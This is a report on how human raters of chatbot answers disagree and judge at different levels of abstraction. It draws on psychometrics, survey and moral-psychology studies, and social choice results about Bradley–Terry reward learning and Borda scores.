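The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, based on how a rater scored different prompts on the same theme. AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, the team divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

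Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Raters who were less consistent by this measure therefore tended to be more permissive, so their inconsistency is not just random noise.

To see how this might affect pooled verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts. In that case, removing only the less consistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the raters at random might also have changed some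 close verdicts, but the paper does not include that comparison.

A more serious problem is that this measure does not use repeated ratings. Suppose one rater believes that a chatbot should never discuss methods of self-harm. She gives every prompt on that theme a high score, so she looks consistent. Another rater considers what each answer would enable someone to do. He gives a low score to a prompt asking about risks in order to avoid them and a high score to one asking for instructions, so he looks inconsistent. Removing raters like him would remove consequence-level judgements and keep value-level ones. This explanation would also fit the finding that "consistent" raters are stricter, though nobody seems to have tested it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

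Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the inconsistency. The team replies that raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items were still inconsistent on others. Inconsistency also varied with the content and wording of prompts, which suggests that it was not all carelessness. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of who was inconsistent, so there was no obvious group of bad raters to screen out. This reply is reasonable for the reactor prompts but weaker for the greetings, because someone who passes an attention check may still not bother to think about how good a "Hi there!" is.

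### Why steady raters can still disagree about the question

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent over time and across wordings, answer orders, and items about the same value. The honesty rater and the tone rater would both pass all four checks, because each applies a single standard throughout. The results would not distinguish a rater who judged honesty from the others, even if she were the only one in a hundred.

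Consistency checks could make a level mismatch worse. The paper suggests giving more weight to reliable raters when training a reward model, but some levels of judgement are probably easier to apply consistently than others. Length and politeness are visible on the page, while honesty can be subtle and judging consequences involves guesswork. Suppose the tone rater repeats 95% of her choices and the honesty rater repeats 75%. If developers use those figures as weights, the weighting shifts from 50–50 to 56–44 in favour of tone.

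### Comparing how people use a question

Finding this kind of difference requires comparing raters with each other. One approach comes from educational testing, where researchers worry about questions that are unfair to some groups. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definition, which is that a question shows **differential item functioning** if equally able people have unequal chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never watched cricket, even if they are just as good at maths.

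To apply this to chatbot ratings, researchers could match raters from two groups who agree on narrower questions, such as which answer is more honest and which reads better, and then compare how they answer the broad question of which is more helpful. If the matched raters still disagree, "helpful" may mean different things to them, or they may be weighing the same qualities differently.

This method works only if the narrower questions mean the same thing to everyone, and researchers cannot establish that by comparing each doubtful question with all the others. They also have to choose which groups to compare. If every country has the same mix of raters who focus on tone and raters who focus on honesty, comparing countries will not reveal the difference between those two kinds of raters.

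King and colleagues developed another method, **anchoring vignettes**, for surveys in which people use a rating scale differently. They asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate how much say five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water had, including Alison, who supported an opposition candidate likely to win, and Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate Moses should reflect how they use the scale. The researchers can then record whether each respondent placed themselves below Moses, level with him, or somewhere above him among the others.

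The correction can reverse a result. In 2002 the team surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The Chinese respondents still reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents. After the correction, the Mexican respondents ranked higher, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

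Developers could use a similar method by asking all raters to score a fixed set of sample answers. This would help when some raters score more generously than others, but it would not correct a level mismatch. The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. It also assumes that everyone understands the descriptions the same way and places them on the same single dimension. King and colleagues note that this second assumption would fail if some respondents thought about influence through elections and others about influence through personal connections.

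Raters who judge at different levels of abstraction break that assumption. The tone rater would rank the polished sample above the candid one, and the honesty rater would do the opposite. Stretching either rater's scale can't make the two orders match. The disagreement would be a warning sign, but the simplest version of the method discards it by treating inconsistent rankings as ties.

### What correcting for harshness can and cannot do

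Examiners use a more elaborate method for markers who are harsh or lenient. The **many-facet Rasch model** estimates the ability of each examinee, the severity of each marker and the difficulty of each criterion together. The psychometrician Thomas Eckes explains it in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). For examinee n, criterion i, marker j and mark k, the model is:

ln(P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

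Here θₙ is the examinee's ability, βᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion, αⱼ is the severity of the marker, and τₖ is how hard it is to get mark k rather than the mark below. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of getting the higher mark. If ability is 2, criterion difficulty is 0.5, severity is 1 and τₖ is 0, the right side is 0.5, so the chance of getting the higher of the two marks is 62%. With a more lenient marker, whose severity is 0, that chance rises to 82%.

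Eckes applied the model to 307 essays from a test of German as a foreign language. Two of 18 trained markers scored each essay, and a third scored some of them. The harshest and most lenient markers were 4.64 units apart, so the odds of getting the higher of two adjacent marks were about 100 times greater with the most lenient marker. On a scale from 2 to 5, a typical essay would average 3.00 from the harshest marker and 4.23 from the most lenient. The model can adjust for this by estimating the mark each examinee would have received from a marker of average severity.

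Repeated ratings can also show that a disagreement is less serious than it looks. Two of the markers gave the same final mark to only 24% of the essays they shared, but one of them never gave a lower mark than the other, and they largely agreed about which essays were better. High agreement, however, does not prove that marks are accurate, according to the Council of Europe chapter, because markers could all be concentrating on the same superficial features. For example, chatbot raters would agree very well if they all judged responses by length.

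The model corrects for severity by subtracting the same αⱼ from everything a marker scores, so the correction cannot change the order in which a marker ranks things. Suppose three raters score the polished answer, the candid answer and a gently worded answer that cautiously recommends telling the friend. The scores below are out of 10, and the correction moves each rater's average to the group average of 5. This is simpler than fitting the full model, but it also leaves each rater's order unchanged.

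| Rater | Polished | Gentle | Candid | Rater's average | Scores after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient tone rater | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Harsh tone rater | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7, 5, 3 |
| Harsh honesty rater | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3, 5, 7 |

The two tone raters differed only in harshness, so the correction makes their scores identical. The honesty rater was exactly as harsh as the second tone rater, so she gets the same adjustment, but she still ranks the answers in the opposite order. Averaging the corrected scores gives 5.7 for the polished answer, 5 for the gentle one and 4.3 for the candid one, which is the same order as the tone raters' ranking but with smaller gaps.

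Preference comparisons don't need a correction for rater severity. A harsh rater marks down both answers, so her harshness cancels out when she chooses between them, which is why the Bradley–Terry model has no severity term. The basic many-facet model therefore corrects for a problem that comparisons don't have, and it does not address the mismatch in abstraction levels.

### Markers who care about different things

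An extended version of the model is more useful here because it adds a term for each combination of marker and criterion, which allows a marker to be strict about one criterion and lenient about another. In Eckes's data, 18.5% of the 54 such combinations departed substantially from the basic model's predictions, compared with only 3.9% of the combinations of marker and examinee. The markers were fairly even-handed between examinees but much less so between criteria. This matches an earlier result in Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (2005).

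In studies published in 2008 and 2009, he found that experienced markers fell into distinct types. Some concentrated on vocabulary and syntax, while others gave considerably more weight to correctness or fluency. Training and routine use of the criteria had not made these markers interchangeable. Whether training works better for chatbot raters is a separate question.

Vocabulary, syntax, correctness and fluency all describe the text itself, so the markers were applying different criteria at the surface level (this report's term, not Eckes's). The types are therefore not quite examples of level mismatch. Chatbot raters may also be thinking about consequences and values, which gives them more ways to differ. They are probably no more alike than trained examiners with a marking guide.

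The extended model could detect some of these differences, but only if each rater scored several criteria on many answers and there was enough overlap between raters to compare them. Eckes's team created this overlap by having one marker score two essays from each of the other 17 markers' piles. A dataset of single overall choices contains no information about separate criteria, however many raters overlap. Even with separate scores, the model could show that a rater was unusually strict about honesty only if honesty was one of the criteria scored.

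## What people say about principles and about cases

Changing only the wording of a question can shift people's answers. Survey researchers and psychologists have found larger shifts when they replace a question about a general principle with one about a particular policy, person or act. Very little of this work concerns AI, but it gives some idea of how much answers can depend on how abstract the question is.

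### Agreement that disappears in particular cases

In the 1950s, many political theorists held that a democracy needs nearly universal agreement on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether such agreement existed. They took a random sample of 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

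Interviewers asked voters whether they agreed that democracy is the best form of government, that majority vote should decide who holds office, and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. They also asked whether minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions and to seek majority support. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each statement.

The same voters responded to ten statements that applied the principles. Five were about majority rule, such as whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on a tax-funded project, and whether residents should stop a legally elected Communist or a legally elected black mayor from taking office. The other five were about minority rights, such as whether someone should be allowed to give a speech against religion in the city, and whether a Communist should be allowed to run for mayor.

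None of the ten statements reached 90% agreement in either town. On six, between 25% and 75% of voters in each town agreed, which is closer to an even split than to unanimity. On four statements, most Ann Arbor voters gave the answer Prothro and Grigg considered undemocratic, and most Tallahassee voters did so on six.

People with more education gave more democratic answers, but most of the highly educated (75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee) would still have let only taxpayers vote on tax-funded projects. Prothro and Grigg argue that this contradicts the principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, because people who pay no tax are still citizens and spending is a matter of policy. They accept that there may be good arguments for restricting the vote, but argue that nobody can consistently support the restriction and also accept the principle without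 qualification.

Probably few people accepted the principle without qualification. Someone who tells an interviewer that every citizen should have an equal chance probably has some exceptions in mind, or would think of some if given a minute. Some of the near-unanimous agreement may also have come from people with no settled opinion.

Prothro and Grigg also acknowledge that voters interpreted the particular statements differently. They infer that voters who would silence a Communist speaker were reacting to communism and not to free speech, since those voters supported free speech in general. In the terms used for AI ratings, a voter who thinks about the right to speak is judging at the value level, while one who thinks about what a Communist might achieve with an audience is judging at the consequence level. The survey recorded voters' answers but not the level at which they judged.

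People's answers about cases do not always reflect their real views better than their answers about principles do. Of the Tallahassee voters, 42% said that a black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a few months earlier a black candidate had campaigned for that office without any obstruction from white residents. In this instance, people's behaviour was closer to their principles than to their answers about the case.

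### Accepting a principle and rejecting a policy

Researchers have found a similar gap in attitudes to race. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017), in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality*, describe the "apparent paradox" that white Americans accept equality as an ideal yet reject interventions designed to achieve it, such as affirmative action and busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods.

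Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans’ Diversity Attitudes*, used a nationally representative survey to measure the gap between support for diversity in principle and support for policies that promote it. They combined several questions into a scale for each. The two scales had the same minimum and maximum, so they could subtract one score from the other. Support for the principle was substantially higher on average. Race and party affiliation helped predict the size of a person's gap, but substantial gaps were common among Americans of different races and across the political spectrum.

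The team also compared support for diversity in principle with how close people felt to others from different backgrounds, and found another gap. People with a large gap on policy tended to have a large gap on closeness. Some of this correlation is built into the method, because both gaps are measured from the same score for support in principle, and anyone who scores very high on it is likely to have two large gaps. The correlation might also reflect a general tendency to endorse ideals and hesitate over particulars.

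One common explanation of the gap is that people hold prejudices they no longer express openly. Dixon and colleagues assess the strengths and limits of prejudice-based explanations and argue that researchers should pay more attention to how ordinary people understand the gap.

A person can accept a principle and reject a policy without contradicting herself. She might support racial equality but believe that busing does little to achieve it, which is a belief about consequences. Or she might believe that affirmative action works but object to it because she thinks colleges should ignore an applicant's race, in which case two of her values conflict. Subtracting her score on one scale from her score on the other cannot distinguish either case from prejudice. The subtraction also requires a given score to represent the same strength of support on both scales, but a vague ideal that requires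 nothing of people is easier to endorse than a specific policy.

The same reply applies to chatbot ratings. Suppose a rater says chatbots should be honest, then prefers the polished answer about the friend's cheating partner to the candid one. She may not care much about honesty, or she may doubt the user has the facts right and think an honest adviser would say less. Her two responses are compatible, but a developer who knew only her stated principle would have expected her to prefer the candid answer.

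### Concrete wording can also raise support

In both of these examples, support was higher for the principle than for its application, but an experiment on income inequality had the opposite result. In *Does support for redistribution mean what we think it means?*, Margalit and Raviv (2024) gave each of 1,500 American adults one of four versions of a question. The most abstract asked whether income differences between rich and poor should be reduced. The standard version, used in large international surveys, asked whether the government should be responsible for reducing them. Another asked about intervening in the market. The most concrete asked about the government reducing these differences by raising taxes on higher earners and giving income assistance to people with lower incomes.

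Support was 72% for the most concrete version, about nine percentage points higher than for the standard version and 13 points higher than for the most abstract one. Margalit and Raviv connect this to earlier research, which found that Americans tend to favour limited government as a principle but like many liberal policies when asked about them individually.

The gap between income groups changed more than the average did. High earners were 14 points more likely than low earners to support reducing income differences in the abstract, but 17 points less likely to support the taxes and assistance, a swing of 31 points. Margalit and Raviv think naming the policies made people more aware of what they stood to gain or lose. The difference remained when they took education into account, which makes it less likely that high earners simply understood the concrete question better.

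A developer who knew only the abstract answers could not have calculated the concrete ones. Adding 13 points would give the right total for this sample but the wrong figure for both income groups. If the sample were split evenly between high and low earners, support would have risen by nearly 30 points among low earners and fallen slightly among high earners. For Prothro and Grigg's voters, the developer would usually have had to subtract points instead. The direction and size of the gap depend on the topic, the people and the application the researchers chose.

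The choice of application matters because a concrete question is rarely just the abstract one reworded. A person who wants the government to reduce inequality through better schools can answer yes to the general question and no to the one about taxes without contradicting herself, because she is judging a different proposal.

### What people had in mind

Another survey by Margalit and Raviv more closely resembles the problem with pooled ratings, because everyone answered the same question. They asked 1,000 American adults the standard question, and 67% said that reducing income differences definitely or probably should be the government's responsibility. About half of the sample then explained in their own words which government actions they had in mind.

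Forty per cent described only the general goal of reducing inequality, without naming a policy. Only 3% mentioned both higher taxes on the rich and help for the poor, the combination that researchers usually assume people mean. In total, 26% mentioned at least one of the two. Others named different measures, such as a higher minimum wage or more spending on education.

People may have given vague explanations only because they did not want to write much. To check this, Margalit and Raviv gave the rest of the sample a list of six possible meanings. Fewer than 30% chose taxes and assistance as the closest to what they had in mind, so reluctance to write is probably not the whole explanation. In both versions, however, people described their thinking after they had answered, and some may have worked out a meaning only when asked for one.

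The survey does not use the three levels of judgement, and its answers fit them imperfectly. A person who thinks only of the goal is probably judging a value, but one who thinks of the minimum wage could be judging its effects, its fairness or both. Still, the 67% majority combines people who had quite different questions in mind, and a majority vote for the polished answer might do the same.

### Moral judgements of people in general and of one person

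Psychologists and philosophers have run more controlled versions of this comparison. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, studied whether people think someone can be responsible for an action that was bound to happen. They asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions. Over 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

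Some students then answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. When asked whether Bill is fully morally responsible for killing them, 72% said yes.

If Bill is responsible, then a person in Universe A can be responsible, so the two majorities contradict each other. No student gave contradictory answers, because each answered only one version. But if the two groups were alike, at least 58% of students (86 + 72 − 100) would have contradicted themselves if asked both questions, unless they noticed the conflict and changed an answer.

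The story about Bill was longer than the abstract question, so some students may have forgotten which universe he lived in. Nichols and Knobe therefore tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family, and asked whether it is possible that he is fully responsible. Half of the students said yes, which is lower than the 72% for the longer story but still far above the 14% for the abstract question.

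### Why a particular person changes the verdict

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was the cause, so they compared two men in Universe A, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, report that 64% of participants thought the rapist could be fully responsible, compared with 23% for the tax cheat. Both questions were about a named man and a specific crime, so concreteness cannot explain the difference.

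Nichols and Knobe tentatively conclude that most people hold a theory under which nobody in Universe A is responsible, and that strong emotion stops them from applying it properly. On this account, the abstract answer is a better guide to what people believe. Nichols and Knobe also consider the possibility that emotional reactions are a normal part of judging responsibility, in which case answers about particular people would be the better guide. They compare this with language, where researchers would learn little about how people speak by asking them to state the rules of syntax.

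Mandelbaum and Ripley cite a 2012 study that complicates the emotional explanation. In that study, patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion answered Nichols and Knobe's questions much as healthy people did. If emotion were the main cause, the gap between the abstract and concrete answers should have been smaller for the patients.

Mandelbaum and Ripley propose instead that people unconsciously believe an agent must be responsible whenever someone or something breaks a norm. The story about Bill triggers this belief because he commits murder, while the abstract question doesn't trigger it because it mentions no act. When the belief conflicts with the idea that people in Universe A are not responsible, people keep the one they hold more firmly and blame Bill.

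Only some concrete details affect how much responsibility people assign. In one experiment that Mandelbaum and Ripley review, people read about a world in which earlier events determine everyone's actions. They assigned more responsibility to a man who killed his wife than to people in that world in general. They also assigned more to a man who gave money to an orphanage, but that difference was not statistically significant.

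The tax cheat is harder for Mandelbaum and Ripley to explain. He also breaks a norm, yet only 23% thought he could be fully responsible, not much more than the 14% for people in general. They reply that a worse and more emotionally charged crime creates a stronger conflict between beliefs, which makes people more inclined to blame. That is plausible, but it gives emotion an important role again.

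Another experiment fits neither explanation very well. In *Is Desert in the Details?*, Freiman and Nichols asked participants whether people deserve extra money they earn solely because of genetic advantages. The average answer was 2.78 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as the midpoint. Other participants read about Amy and Beth, two jazz singers who practise equally hard. Beth has a naturally better voice, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. The average agreement that Beth deserves the extra money was 4.57, and in a matching story about two jugglers it was 4.86.

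Nobody in these stories does anything wrong, and the stories are unlikely to provoke much emotion. A simpler explanation may be that they contain relevant information that the abstract question leaves out. Beth practises hard, sings impressively and gives her audience something they choose to pay for. A reader can decide she deserves the money for those reasons without having a view about genetic luck in general. The groups were also small, with 32 people in each statistical comparison.

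The result complicates philosophers' appeals to common sense. John Rawls argued that people do not deserve what they gain through natural talent, and many political philosophers regard this as an obvious moral truth. David Miller, by contrast, points out that we admire a musician's skill without asking how she acquired it. Each side could cite half of Freiman and Nichols's results as evidence that ordinary people share its view.

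### Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

In all these experiments, researchers changed the question. Other research suggests that people might think about the same question more or less abstractly depending on how distant its subject seems. According to **construal level theory**, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, involve people unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, you are more likely to think about what to wear and how to get there.

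If the theory is right, a rater comparing AI answers might ask which is more honest when picturing the user as a distant stranger, but think about what will happen tomorrow when picturing a close friend. Developers could then move raters between levels of abstraction just by changing how they introduce the task.

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, applied the theory to morality. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract while excuses depend on details, so people should judge distant acts more strictly by principle. One of their stories was about a woman who cuts up an old national flag to use as cleaning rags. People might think of this as desecrating a national symbol when it seems distant, but as reusing worn-out cloth when it seems close. As predicted, people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when they imagined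 the acts as more distant.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, expected to confirm this by manipulating abstraction directly. They asked 34 students about improving and maintaining their health. To encourage abstract thinking, they had half explain why they would do it, then give a reason for that reason, and so on. The rest had to describe how they would do it in increasing detail. All of them then judged four acts, including the one in the flag story and cheating in an exam. On a scale where 5 is extremely unacceptable, the average was 2.55 for students who had thought about why and 3.67 for those who had thought about how, so abstract thinking had apparently made them more lenient. Three more experiments had similar results, and when Gong and Medin repeated one of the original experiments on distance in time, the distant acts again received milder judgements.

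In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the disagreement by repeating experiments from both teams with students in Belgrade. They registered their plans in advance and, for the experiments on distance, used larger samples than the originals. The table shows how each change affected judgements of wrongdoing.

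| Change | Eyal and colleagues, Israel | Gong and Medin, United States | Žeželj and Jokić, Serbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the act next year instead of tomorrow | Harsher | Milder | No clear difference |
| Judging from another person's viewpoint instead of one's own | Harsher | Not tested | Harsher |
| Thinking about why instead of how beforehand | Possibly milder, but inconclusive | Milder | Milder |

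The Israeli result in the last row comes from Eyal's later attempt to repeat Gong and Medin's experiment. Each row shows a different pattern, so time, viewpoint and abstract thinking do not seem to have the same effect. Details can also affect judgement in either direction. Gong and Medin suggest that Israeli students may have treated mitigating details as genuine excuses, while American students saw them as poor ones, though nobody had tested this.

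### The large replication

These experiments assumed that distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested that assumption with 11,775 participants from 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of an everyday action, one giving its purpose and the other its method. For locking a door, the choices might be "securing the house" and "putting a key in the lock". The study did not examine moral judgement.

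The team measured each effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For distance in time, the original experiment's effect was 0.92 and the new estimate was 0.08. On a form with 19 actions, people chose the abstract description an average of 9.41 times when they imagined the distant future and 9.09 times when they imagined the near future. For distance in space, the original effect was 0.55 and the new estimate was 0.04. An event's likelihood made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.03.

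Social distance had an effect of −0.27, the opposite of the theory's prediction. The descriptions seem to have caused this, because the abstract ones tended to sound more positive and people may have preferred flattering descriptions of those close to them. When the team adjusted for this, the effect disappeared.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticizes the replication. It argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some attempts to create distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a new experiment in which distance in time did have an effect.

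Inattention probably does not explain the result, because the estimate for time was still 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check. That check is weaker evidence against the objection about translation. But other evidence also suggests that the earlier literature exaggerated these effects. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a presentation at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate in new tests with 6,513 participants in total.

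Developers therefore have little reason to expect that asking raters to imagine a distant or nearby user will reliably change how abstractly they judge. Asking people directly to think more abstractly may work better. While choosing a measure for their study, Calderon and colleagues told people to imagine events in more abstract or concrete terms and checked whether five tests of abstract thinking detected the difference. Only the test with the descriptions of actions did. The other four may just be poor tests on a computer, or "thinking abstractly" may cover several abilities and habits that do not change together.

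### What applies to ratings of AI answers

Most of these studies compare answers to different questions, whereas a level mismatch arises when raters interpret one question differently. But an ambiguous question can work like a mixture of several clear ones. Suppose some people interpret a question as Nichols and Knobe's abstract version, to which 14% say yes, and the rest interpret it as the story about the house fire, to which 72% say yes. If 30% of people interpret it as the abstract version, about 55% of the pooled answers will be yes. If 40% do, about 49% will be yes, so the majority changes even though nobody has changed their opinion about either question.

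These figures come from an unusually large gap and don't measure how often chatbot raters interpret a question differently. Margalit and Raviv's survey suggests that such differences are common for broad political questions. They may be less common for preference comparisons, because every rater sees the same prompt and two answers. The tone, harm and honesty raters, for example, are all thinking about the same friend and her partner.

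Nichols and Knobe changed how general the question was, from any person to Bill, but both versions asked for a moral judgement. Generality is a different kind of abstraction from the three levels of judgement, which concern what a rater evaluates. A rater can judge a value such as honesty in one particular answer, and a researcher can ask a general question about consequences, such as whether blunt advice usually ends friendships. So the 86% and 72% do not measure the difference between raters who judge values and raters who judge consequences.

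The evidence applies more directly when one group approves general rules for a chatbot, as in public votes on principles for AI, and another group rates its answers. Nearly everyone might agree that a chatbot should be honest and avoid causing harm, and still be as divided over the candid answer as Prothro and Grigg's voters were over the Communist speaker. A developer could not tell from the vote on principles which answer people would choose.

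These studies also don't establish that either kind of response should take priority. Rawls recommended a process he called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her principles with her judgements about cases and revises whichever she is less willing to keep. Someone who saw both of Nichols and Knobe's questions might decide that Bill is not responsible, or that people in Universe A can be responsible. A rater who sees one pair of answers and clicks on the better one has no opportunity to compare and revise her views this way.

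## What reward learning does with ratings made at different levels

When people interpret one question in different ways, the pooled result depends on how many choose each interpretation. Reward learning then turns the pooled results for many pairs of answers into one score per answer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other group decisions, explains fairly precisely what those scores represent.

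### The pooled probability

Suppose many raters compare answer A with answer B. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of raters who judge at the surface, consequence and value levels, and let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the chance that a rater at each level prefers A. A randomly chosen rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

In the original friend example, each level had a third of the raters. The tone and harm raters always chose the polished answer and the honesty rater never did, so the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0, or about 67%.

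*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for a population with several types of user. A level can take the place of a type, though the paper does not discuss levels. With levels, however, the weights can change from prompt to prompt, because the same rater might judge a poem by its style and medical advice by its consequences.

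A single set of Bradley–Terry scores usually can't reproduce these pooled probabilities. Take three answers to the friend question. A is the polished answer that recommends nothing, B gently recommends telling the friend, and C recommends it bluntly. Suppose 60% of raters judge style and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% judge consequences and rank them B, C, A, because they think the friend will be better off knowing and that gentle advice is more likely to work.

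Everyone prefers B to C, and 60% prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The model therefore predicts that nearly everyone prefers A to C, but only 60% do.

The problem remains even if each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose each group gives its favourite a score of 4, its next choice 2 and its last choice 0. Raters then choose A over B 54% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, those figures imply that raters would choose A over C about 90% of the time, but they actually do so 64% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of them.

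### How much influence each level has

Because the weights add up to 1, the formula can also show how far the pooled result is from an even split:

P(A over B) − 0.5 = w₁(P₁ − 0.5) + w₂(P₂ − 0.5) + w₃(P₃ − 0.5)

A level's influence is its share of raters multiplied by how far those raters are from splitting evenly. Raters who see no difference at their level effectively choose at random, so they add nothing to that level's influence. If only a quarter of the raters judging consequences noticed that A and B would have different effects, and the rest chose at random, A's lead over B would grow from 60–40 to 75–25.

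The formula doesn't measure how much is at stake. A rater who thinks A will leave the friend in a bad marriage gets one vote, and so does a rater who finds B's second sentence clumsy. Higher stakes can make a rater more consistent, but only up to a point. In a Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose scores for the two answers differ by 1 chooses the answer they score higher 73% of the time. A gap of 5 raises that to 99%, and a gap of 50 adds less than one more percentage point.

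Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose each mention makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 50 units. The average user gains 9.2 units, but users vote against mentioning the grant by four to one.

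No algorithm can recover how much each person gains or loses from votes alone. For example, half the people in one population might gain 3 units from getting B instead of A, while the other half lose 1. In a second population, half might gain 1 and half lose 3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B is better by 1 on average in the first and worse by 1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that when raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise, any method's estimate of the average scores can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with only two raters and two answers.

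In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this can reduce users' average benefit. They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that users choose between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which differences in benefit are multiplied by a number called sharpness. If sharpness is 5 and each user makes one comparison, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average benefit. When sharpness is very high, the worst case for reward learning is at least about twice as bad as for the best method. The usual penalty for drifting from the original language model can make reward learning far worse, with losses that grow exponentially with sharpness.

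These are worst cases, and they assume people rate answers for their own benefit. But a consequence rater estimates what will happen to someone else, while a style rater may not care much about either answer. Averaging across levels requires a common unit, which may not exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Reward learning ranks answers by average win rate

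An answer's **Borda score** is its average chance of being preferred to another answer drawn from the candidates. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and fits a separate score for each answer.

The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would reduce the total penalty. For an answer a, this happens when

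average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = average over c of P(a over c)

Here c stands for each candidate in turn, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for a, and the right side is a's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that actually wins more often must get the higher score.

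According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results, and several people later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to reward learning with mixed raters. Shirali and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

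Borda scores are often a reasonable guide. If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, then A also has the higher Borda score, because any rater who ranks B above a third answer must rank A above it too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this property to show that pooled training correctly orders the pairs on which all groups agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda scores match average benefit if disagreement affects every answer in the same way, as random carelessness might. Raters judging at different levels disagree a lot about an answer that is elegant but unhelpful and very little about one that is good in every respect, so their disagreement doesn't meet this condition.

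### How a third answer changes the winner

If A and B are the only candidates, A wins 60 to 40. Adding C makes B the winner, although no rater changes their mind. The table shows the votes and what a fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the answer named first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

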